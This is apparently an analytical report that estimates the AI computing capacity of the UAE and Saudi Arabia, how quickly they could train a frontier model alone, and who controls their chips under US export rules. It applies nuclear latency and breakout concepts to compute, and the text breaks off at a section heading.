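# States with many AI chips but no frontier laboratory: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

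## What it means to hold AI chips without a frontier laboratory

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are Gulf monarchies whose governments have made artificial intelligence central to their plans for an economy after oil. Both buy advanced AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models, and host data centers that serve US technology firms. Neither has a laboratory that trains models as capable as the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the US firms left or Washington ended the arrangements, the two countries' ability to train such a model alone would depend on how useful chips are without people who know how to use them.

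Six organizations matter most:

- G42 is the Abu Dhabi technology group behind most of the UAE's large AI projects.
- Core42 is G42's subsidiary for cloud computing and data centers.
- MGX is a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company that puts money into AI firms and infrastructure.
- MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a research university in Abu Dhabi whose staff train models of their own.
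- The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.
- Humain is the AI company that PIF launched in May 2025 to buy chips, build data centers and develop models.

### Chips, training and the frontier

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. This suits neural network training, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, a job that splits well into parallel pieces. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, which engineers first designed to draw images. AI researchers began using them around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim et al., *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). "Compute" is the calculating capacity of such chips. A training run is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. Nvidia's H100, a chip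 from 2022, can perform about 10^15 of these a second at its peak. Analysts often convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up their capacity.

A model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers first choose the design of the network and the data. In pre-training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the weights so that the model predicts its data better. In post-training, developers teach the model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues count data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs, and add the skilled people who produce them and operate the training. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a government can count, sell or withhold. This is one reason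 discussions of national AI power often begin with chip numbers.

A frontier model is about as capable as the best model publicly released at the time. Regulators need a test they can apply before a model exists, so they have tended to use training compute as a proxy for capability. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, more than any training run had used by September 2024, and noted that governments intended it to rise. OpenAI's GPT-2 took an estimated 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 an estimated 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), such estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models whose developers disclose little. Any figure for how many chips a frontier model requires is therefore rough, and who will run them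 is a further question.

### Latency and breakout in arms control

Arms control has long dealt with states that have the means to build a weapon but have not built one. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines nuclear latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its existing technology if it chose to. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, define latency more narrowly, as operating a plant that enriches uranium or one that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, the two routes to bomb material. By their count, 32 states have met this definition at some point, while only ten have obtained weapons.

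Sagan also separates latency from nuclear self-sufficiency, meaning how independent of outside help a weapons program could be. No state has ever built a bomb entirely on its own. Even the first American and Soviet programs drew on foreign scientists, and the Soviet program also drew on spies. Both ideas apply to the Gulf states, because the question is how fast they could train a frontier model if their main helpers left.

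Japan is the standard example of a latent state, a status that depends on capacity and not on intent. Its civilian program handles plutonium on a larger scale than that of any other state without nuclear weapons, according to Albessard's *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) records about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, of which 9.9 tons were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. All the nuclear material in the country is under international inspection. Albessard finds no proof that Japanese leaders ever pursued latency as a strategy, and none of the government studies that examined a weapons program, in 1968, 1970 and 1995, recommended one.

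Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated in 1977, in a study that Sagan reviews, that Japan and eight other advanced states could each build a nuclear weapon within a year. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave similar figures for Japan in the Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026), of six months to a year for a uranium weapon and up to two years for a plutonium one. The longer estimate is for plutonium, which Japan already holds by the ton. Beyond a certain point, more plutonium does not shorten the time to a weapon, because the remaining work is in metallurgy, detonation and miniaturization. According to Albessard, Japan has not fully mastered any of these.

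Breakout time is a narrower and more precise number. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) defines it as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, usually 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium stockpile and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which lengthened its breakout time to at least a year for a decade. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, said the year was meant to give other governments time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

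The one-year "breakout" figure counted the time Iran would need to make enough fissile material for a bomb, not the time to build a working weapon. US intelligence estimated that the remaining steps would also take about a year, but assumed that Iran could do both jobs in parallel, so the total was still about a year. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could probably make a bomb's worth of material in less than a week, while the Arms Control Association estimated that building warheads would still take something like six months. By these estimates, treating the breakout time as the time to a bomb would have understated the time needed by a factor of more than twenty.

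### From uranium to compute

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest comparison of compute and uranium. In both cases, a long and expensive industrial process turns raw material into something that can be harmless or dangerous. Miners and processors turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which centrifuges enrich to a low or high level. Factories turn silicon and other materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. They point out that the chip corresponds to the centrifuge rather than the uranium. Data is the material that goes through the machine, and a data center corresponds to an enrichment plant.

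Both arms-control terms then apply to AI. A state has compute latency if it holds enough AI chips to train a frontier model but has not trained one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats breakout time as how long an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities, such as building a secret data center. For a state that depends on foreign partners, the useful measure of breakout time is how long it would take to complete a frontier model after deciding to train independently, which corresponds to the time needed to build a working weapon. The Iranian figure corresponds only to the time the chips need to do the training computation, which can be short for a large stock.

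The comparison breaks down in three places that matter for the Gulf.

Chips age much faster than fissile material. In 2025, radioactive decay reduced the 9.9 tons of plutonium Japan held domestically by a little over two kilograms, about 0.02 percent. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) described the H100 as approaching the end of its life when the chip was four years old. An old chip still does the same arithmetic, but it loses value, mostly because newer chips do more with the same electricity and floor space. A government that stops receiving new chips therefore falls behind rivals that have them.

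Chips can also be reused, whereas plutonium leaves the stockpile when it goes into a reactor or a warhead. A failed training run wastes time and electricity but leaves the hardware in place. However, idle chips do not give a state a head start the way a stockpile of partly enriched uranium does. Iran's breakout time could fall to a week because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort of reaching weapons grade. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that somebody has already trained, and a state that starts from another developer's published weights has acquired a model, at least in part, rather than trained one independently.

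Nuclear breakout time is measured against a fixed amount of material. The working figure was 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2015, and it hasn't changed. The compute used to train AI models, however, has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). At that pace, a state that spends two years matching today's largest training run will finish with a sixteenth of the compute used in the largest run at that time. A breakout time for compute therefore has to give the date of the frontier it refers to.

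### Two states, two kinds of shortage

Suppose state A has 10,000 H100s and a laboratory whose staff have trained several strong models, while state B has 500,000 H100s and no laboratory. Which is closer to training a frontier model?

B could finish a large training run much sooner than A. If the chips sustain 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run job, A's stock performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and B's about 1.7 × 10^25. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the 2024 line, would take A nearly ten months and B less than a week. If the line doubles every six months, it will be near 2 × 10^27 at the end of 2026. A run of that size would occupy all of A's chips for about sixteen years and all of B's for under four months.

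But the chips need only four months if somebody knows what to run on them. B has nobody to choose the design, prepare the data, notice when the run is going wrong, or carry out the post-training. A can get more from its chips than the arithmetic suggests, because better algorithms raise a model's capability without more compute. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is a rough counterpart to A. It reportedly obtained 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before US export controls tightened. *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim, predicted that this stock would keep DeepSeek competitive for the foreseeable future, but also that later systems might need millions of chips for pre-training alone.

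So A is probably closer as long as it can buy or rent more chips, because buying chips takes less time than building an experienced team. The history of nuclear weapons programs gives some reason to doubt that money and urgency can do much to speed up the rest. In a 2006 study that Sagan reviews, Robert Harney and colleagues broke a first uranium weapons project into 196 tasks and estimated that it would take six and a half years at a normal pace and five in a crash program. If a blockade on chips is tight enough, the order can reverse, because A cannot get more chips while B can still close its gap if foreign researchers are willing to move there.

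Latency therefore has two parts, stock and skill. The usual definition covers only the stock, so B has compute latency and A does not, even though A may well get there first. Each part is most valuable to whoever already has the other. In the simulations of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that already knows how to train frontier models and is six months behind a paused leader catches up in 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader, compared with 12 months in the main example. Nuclear analysts see the same division in East Asia, where Japan has the fissile material and South Korea may be further along in weapons research. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told the Korea Economic Institute that a partnership between them would be "a marriage made in heaven".

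The two parts also overlap less for compute than in the Iranian estimate. Iran could, in theory, enrich uranium while other engineers worked on the warhead. A state needs a team able to design a frontier training run before it can usefully start one, so much of the time spent acquiring skill adds to the time on the chips.

Measuring only what is easy to count has misled analysts before. Sagan shows that one well-known index of nuclear capability, which relied on indicators such as chemical production and car assembly, ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first test. The index gave too little weight to fissile material. Ranking states by AI chips would be the reverse error, because it would count the hardware and leave out the skill.

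The UAE and Saudi Arabia are much nearer to B than to A, although they have some experience training models through G42, MBZUAI and Humain. The total number of chips on their territory also overstates the stock available to their governments, because some of the chips belong to US companies or are used by them, and a government cannot count on directing those.

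## How much AI computing power the UAE and Saudi Arabia have

Most of the chips in the Gulf's AI plans have not arrived. The best-known figures, a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi and 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain, are targets that lie years ahead. News reports tend to run together five quantities that can differ by a factor of ten or more:

- Announced chips appear in a company's or government's plan, often after the words "up to".
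- Licensed chips are the ones that the US government allows a buyer to import.
- Delivered chips have reached the country, though they may still be in crates.
- Powered chips sit in a finished building with enough electricity and cooling to run.
- Connected chips share a network fast enough for them to work on one training run.

Only connected chips can train a large model together. Their number is the hardest to find, because companies mostly announce megawatts (MW).

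### From megawatts to chips

The electricity available to an AI data center's computers, called IT power, is less than the electricity the whole site draws. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, uses IT power in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to about 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others, and a hot climate raises the ratio. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* put the total at about 2 GW for a Texas site with 1.4 GW of IT power. If a Gulf company announces 1 GW and means the whole site, the computers may get only about 700 MW.

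The second step is to divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists both chips and megawatts for several US sites. Meta's data center in Aiken has 58,300 of Nvidia's B300 chips and 129 MW, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, two batches of 100,800 B300s added about 200 MW each, or 2 kilowatts per chip. So one megawatt runs roughly 450 to 500 B300s. The Nvidia GB300 systems named in most of the Gulf deals also use the B300.

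The same Epoch AI entries count a B300 as about 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of B300s equals 1,100 to 1,300 H100-equivalents. A 200 MW cluster would hold 90,000 to 100,000 B300s, or 230,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents.

Computing power per megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip. Huawei's Horinger data center in China, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 170 MW but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, well under half as much per megawatt as Nvidia's current chips provide. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, provides more per megawatt. Epoch AI's projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which mixes Rubin chips with B300s, implies about nine H100-equivalents per Rubin chip. The power figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

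### The November 2025 licenses

On November 19, 2025, the US government approved chip exports to G42 and Humain. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, "Both companies are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. This could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported for Bloomberg the same day that the limit was 35,000 each. That is also the more natural reading, since each company received its own approval, and it would make the total 70,000.

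"The equivalent of" suggests a limit on computing power that a buyer could fill with other chips. At the rates above, 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100-equivalents and need 70 to 77 MW.

This ceiling soon mattered less for the UAE. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more favorable export category, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027, according to Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). Saudi Arabia does not have that status.

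### The United Arab Emirates

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 GW. G42 is building that first phase, a cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* scheduled the first 200 MW for 2026, and The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported that this stage would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips. The conversion above gives nearly the same number of chips.

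The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was probably not running as of mid-November 2026. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* gave a target of the third quarter, which ended in September. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described it as expected in 2026. On November 17, a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described it as "supposed to be live this year".

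Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, lists the site as under construction with 0 MW in operation. Epoch AI gave that figure because its projected opening date had not yet come, not because it had seen that the buildings were idle. Its most recent high-resolution satellite image dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI projects that both will be operating in December 2026, with 253,000 H100-equivalents at a cost of $7.6 billion. It based that date partly on a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late.

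A year after the groundbreaking, the UAE government said that the first batch of chips had arrived in the country and more were on the way, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. It did not give a number.

The remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE is much less certain. Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, but in November 2025 it saw no clear sign of work on any building beyond the first two. The other 4 GW of the campus has no comparable schedule. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the full campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand.

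| UAE | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | May 2025 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 (about 88,000 H100-equivalents) | November 2025 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| | No license needed until 2027 | July 2026 | Hancock |
| Delivered | A first batch, number not given | May 2026 | Wccftech |
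| Powered | No confirmed start; 200 MW due by the end of 2026 | November 2026 | IT Business Net |
| Connected | None confirmed; about 253,000 H100-equivalents if the first 200 MW opens | November 2026 | Epoch AI |

The table covers only the new AI campus, not any AI chips that foreign cloud companies run in their older data centers in the UAE.

### Saudi Arabia

In May 2025 NVIDIA described a plan for Humain to install several hundred thousand NVIDIA chips in Saudi Arabia over five years, with up to 500 MW of capacity and a first cluster of 18,000 GB300s. Six months later the figure became 600,000, but Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that this is an upper limit over three years and includes sites in the United States, so not all of those chips would add to Saudi Arabia's stock. If Humain put all 600,000 in Saudi Arabia as GB300s, they would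 need about 1.2 to 1.3 GW and would be 17 times the number its 2025 license allows.

The press release *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, also from November 2025, announced a data center of at least 500 MW that Humain would develop with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It would be xAI's first large deployment outside the United States. With chips as efficient as Nvidia's B300, 500 MW would power about 550,000 to 650,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the first stage of Stargate UAE. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) still described the project in the future tense.

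In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for up to 84 MW of AI capacity and about 27,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), the first phase is 14 MW with about 6,000 B300s, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. A second phase of 70 MW, with about 21,000 Rubin chips, would follow in mid-2027, subject to final agreements. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW would go to an unnamed US customer.

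The two phases differ more in computing power than in chip numbers. The 6,000 B300s are worth about 15,000 H100-equivalents and the 21,000 Rubin chips perhaps 185,000. The whole plan would come to about 200,000, not far below the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, while using less than half the electricity. But the US customer's share would be about two-thirds of that total. Humain has not said whether the chips in the 84 MW count toward the 600,000.

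In November 2026, the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender, agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million through two loans. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million pays for chips with about 25 MW of IT power, and up to $373 million pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for as much as 1 GW. The grid loan therefore prepares for up to about 40 times as much computing as the chip loan buys.

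Even 25 MW may be too high. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first stage of Stargate UAE works out to $38 million per megawatt for chips and buildings together. At that rate, 25 MW would cost about $950 million. The loan would cover less than a third of that, so Humain presumably has to find the rest elsewhere. If it buys B300s, 25 MW would power about 12,000 chips, equivalent to about 30,000 H100s.

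At the end of August 2026, the chipmaker AMD, the network supplier Cisco and Humain said that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were live and serving customers in Saudi Arabia, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*. They published no chip count. The only firm upper bound on the country's AI computing capacity comes from official Saudi data cited by Hancock. In the first quarter of 2026, all data centers in the country, including ordinary ones for banks, phone companies and websites, had 467 MW of capacity.

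AMD, Cisco and Humain expect to start bringing up to 250 MW of additional capacity online in the second half of 2027. Humain's campus at Neom, a state development project on the Red Sea, is to open in phases from the fourth quarter of that year and eventually reach 360 MW, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Hancock put Humain's 2030 target at 1.9 GW in September 2026, but two months later Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) put it at 3 GW.

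| Saudi Arabia | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some in the US | November 2025 | Middle East AI News |
| | 500 MW site with xAI | November 2025 | *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA* |
| | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain (about 88,000 H100-equivalents) | November 2025 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
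| Delivered | AMD MI355X systems, number not given | August 2026 | Fierce Network |
| Powered | The same AMD systems; 14 MW of B300s due to start by the end of 2026 | August and October 2026 | Fierce Network, EconoTimes |
| Connected | No confirmed size; the first cluster in the 2025 plan was 18,000 GB300s (about 45,000 H100-equivalents) | May 2025 | NVIDIA |

Adding up the computing power of the Saudi projects would overstate how much the country could use for one training run. The projects are on different sites, serve different customers, and use chips from two manufacturers whose software differs.

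### Comparison with the largest clusters

The largest data center in Epoch AI's latest list is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceX's AI division owns. Its estimated IT power has risen from about 946 MW in early November 2026 to 1,246 MW now. This 300 MW increase is one and a half times the size of the first stage of Stargate UAE.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
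| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first stage (projected) | 200 | 253,000 |
| Humain's October 2026 plan (projected) | 84 | about 200,000 |

The first stage of Stargate UAE, at 253,000 H100-equivalents, would have about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2. A cluster that size would have been the largest in the world for a few months between February and June 2025, when the record for a single site rose from 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

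The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled about every seven months since 2024. If that continues, the largest site will have about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, when Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE to reach 2 million. Stargate UAE would then be about two-fifths the size of the largest site, up from a sixth. That depends on construction keeping to a schedule that Epoch AI drew up from images taken before the war with Iran.

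These figures are for whole sites. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are within about 10 kilometers of each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Companies also often divide a site among many jobs and users. The largest training run at any site, American or Gulf, may therefore use far fewer chips than the table shows.

### War damage and the plan to disperse

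The war that began in February 2026 has put these chips at risk of attack. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, AWS's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been attacked.

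Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer campus. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground halls, and sites inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and east, for military and other sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or how the decision would affect costs and dates. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

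The first phase, Stargate UAE, is to stay where it is, with some added protection, while dispersal would affect the other 4 GW. The change is therefore less drastic for training than it sounds, because Stargate UAE is the part with the most definite plans and could still become a single cluster of 2 million H100-equivalents.

In a large training run, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how every weight in the model should change. The groups then average their results, update the model and start the next step. A run repeats this many thousands of times, and at each step the fastest chips sit idle until the slowest exchange finishes. Within a group, chips that hold different parts of the same model exchange data far more often, so they have to be close together.

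Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights together, and at every step each sends the other two bytes per weight, or 2 terabytes. This takes 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second and 0.16 seconds over a link of 100 terabits per second. If the computation in each step takes ten seconds and the chips sit idle during the exchange, the slower link makes the run 16 percent longer and the faster one less than 2 percent. The distance adds little, because light in a fiber takes about a millisecond to travel the roughly 200 kilometers between Abu Dhabi and the mountains of Fujairah.

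Chips spread across several sites can still be used for one large training run if somebody builds very fast links between the sites and has engineers who can make them work. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers this way. Developers can also let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and merge the copies only occasionally. This needs much less bandwidth, but the model usually learns somewhat less from the same amount of computation. Without such links or methods, the largest run would have to fit on the largest single site, however many chips the country had in total.

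Other work is easier to split between sites. Copies of a finished model can answer users from separate sites without exchanging results, and much of post-training is running many copies of a model in parallel to produce practice attempts.

If the chips were dispersed, one strike could no longer destroy most of the country's AI chips. Dispersal protects a training run in progress less well, because if one of several linked sites loses power, the whole run stops until the operators restart it from the last saved copy on the remaining chips. Each site also needs its own substation, cooling, spare parts and air defense, which is a reason to expect a dispersed campus to open more slowly than the original one.

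## Who controls the chips in the Gulf

Up to four parties can have a claim on the same AI chip, and reports about "Emirati" or "Saudi" chips seldom separate them:

- The host is the country where the chip sits, which supplies the site, the electricity and the law.
- The owner holds legal title and can sell, lease or replace the chip.
- The operator runs the machines from day to day.
- The user chooses the programs and data that the chip processes.

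Control of compute is the practical power to decide what a set of chips runs, and it lies mostly with the operator. In a large cluster, users submit jobs to a program called a scheduler, which assigns each job to machines. Whoever holds the administrator accounts can stop a job, give its machines to someone else or lock a user out. A user controls only the share the operator allots to it, and only for as long as the operator honors the contract.

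Owners and host governments have power over the operator. An owner can replace the operator when the contract ends. A host government can change the law, cut the electricity or send police into the building, though seizing the machines would not give it the passwords.

If a Gulf government wanted to use a cluster for three months to train its own model, anyone who could refuse would have some control over that cluster.

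### Four cases

| Chips | Host | Owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Microsoft server in Abu Dhabi | UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42, possibly with Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| 50 MW of Humain's October 2026 plan | Saudi Arabia | Humain, presumably | Humain, presumably | An unnamed US company |
| Core42's 20 MW in Minneapolis | United States | Core42, presumably | Core42, presumably | Core42 and its customers |

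Microsoft obtained a license in late 2025 to bring advanced chips into the UAE, according to The American Bazaar. The Emirati government would have to rent those servers like any other customer, and Microsoft could refuse. Hosting them gives the government no say in what they run, beyond the laws that apply to every business in the country. Microsoft also invested $1.5 billion in G42, the national AI company, in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, and G42 moved workloads onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

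G42 (2025) describes Stargate UAE as a cluster it is building for OpenAI. The partners announced in May 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so the UAE government would need both companies' agreement to use it, even if G42 owns all the chips.

It is not clear that G42 owns every chip. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that Washington had licensed Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE. According to TNW, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW of Stargate online. But G42's license covered only about a third of the roughly 100,000 chips that 200 MW can run. The rest would have to come through a US company's license or the looser rules of July 2026.

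Humain is in a stronger position with the 50 MW that it plans to rent to a US customer. A cloud provider often hands over whole machines and lets the customer install its own software, but the provider's staff still control the building, the network and the power. The Saudi government owns Humain and could order it to take the machines back. Humain would already have the staff and access to do so. The obstacle is the risk of a dispute with Washington, because Humain would be breaking a contract with an American company while its next chips depend on an American license.

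Gulf companies also hold chips abroad. In May 2026 Core42 took 20 MW of capacity in a converted office building in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports* lists other G42 infrastructure in France, California, Texas and New York. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports an agreement to install a supercomputer in India with chips from the US company Cerebras.

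While the partnership lasts, engineers in Abu Dhabi could train an Emirati model on the Minneapolis machines and copy the finished weights home. The chips need no export license because they never leave the United States. They are also the easiest for Washington to freeze, by court order or sanction. Capacity abroad therefore adds little to what the UAE could train after a break with Washington.

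### How US export licensing works

The US government decides who may receive these chips, though it operates none of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American goods and many foreign goods made with American technology. The regulations therefore apply to Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make them.

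Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the user. BIS classifies the most powerful AI chips as 3A090.a and has a related category for servers that contain them. It also sorts countries into groups, with close partners in A:5, countries that raise concerns about missile technology in D:4, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, in D:5.

A seller who needs a license applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can attach conditions that bind the buyer after delivery. The license requirement covers export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer to a new party within the same country. A company in Riyadh that receives chips under a license therefore cannot transfer them to another Saudi company without authorization.

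In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These changes did not lift the license requirement for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because both were in group D:4, where older rules already required a license.

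Licensing gives Washington much more power over future deliveries than over chips already installed. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on chips for companies headquartered in embargoed countries such as China. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS told genuine data center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require them to stop using or servicing their chips.

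### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS loosened the license requirement for the UAE in July 2026 with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register. It moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, but a shipment of AI chips still needs a license unless the final recipient and every end user belong to a category that BIS has approved.

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for AI chips? | Status ends |
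|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | No | No date set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | |
| State-owned companies, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Yes, unless BIS lists them separately | |
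| Any other company | Yes, unless BIS approves a request to join the list | |

The eight US companies and the government agencies, but not G42 or Core42, also gained access to a broader exception for other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data center.

The first row matters most for independent training. An Emirati ministry can now import its own cluster without a license, and this permission does not expire. No other Emirati buyer has that status. However, a ministry would need people to run the cluster, and the UAE's experienced operators work mostly for G42 and other companies. BIS excluded contractors from the approval, so a private firm that used the chips on a ministry's behalf might need its own listing.

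MBZUAI's status is uncertain. BIS did not name it in the rule, and it may count as a government agency or fall under the exclusion for grantees. This status affects whether the university can buy chips directly, and perhaps whether it can be the end user of chips that G42 has imported.

How much the rule frees G42 is debatable. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) concluded that state-backed companies like G42 could now buy millions of AI chips. TNW put more weight on the rule's expiry date, because nobody can finance a multi-gigawatt campus on permission that lasts only months.

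The second reading fits the facts better. G42's license-free period runs for just under nine months. In that time G42 can use only as many new chips as it has powered buildings for, and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was not confirmed to be running in November. G42 could import more chips and store them, but stored chips lose value.

BIS can also reverse the rule quickly. The law it acted under exempts export controls from the usual notice, public comment and waiting period, and the rule took effect four days before it was published in the Federal Register. Just Security warned that new leadership in Washington or changed relationships in the region could put the arrangement at risk.

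### US ownership of G42

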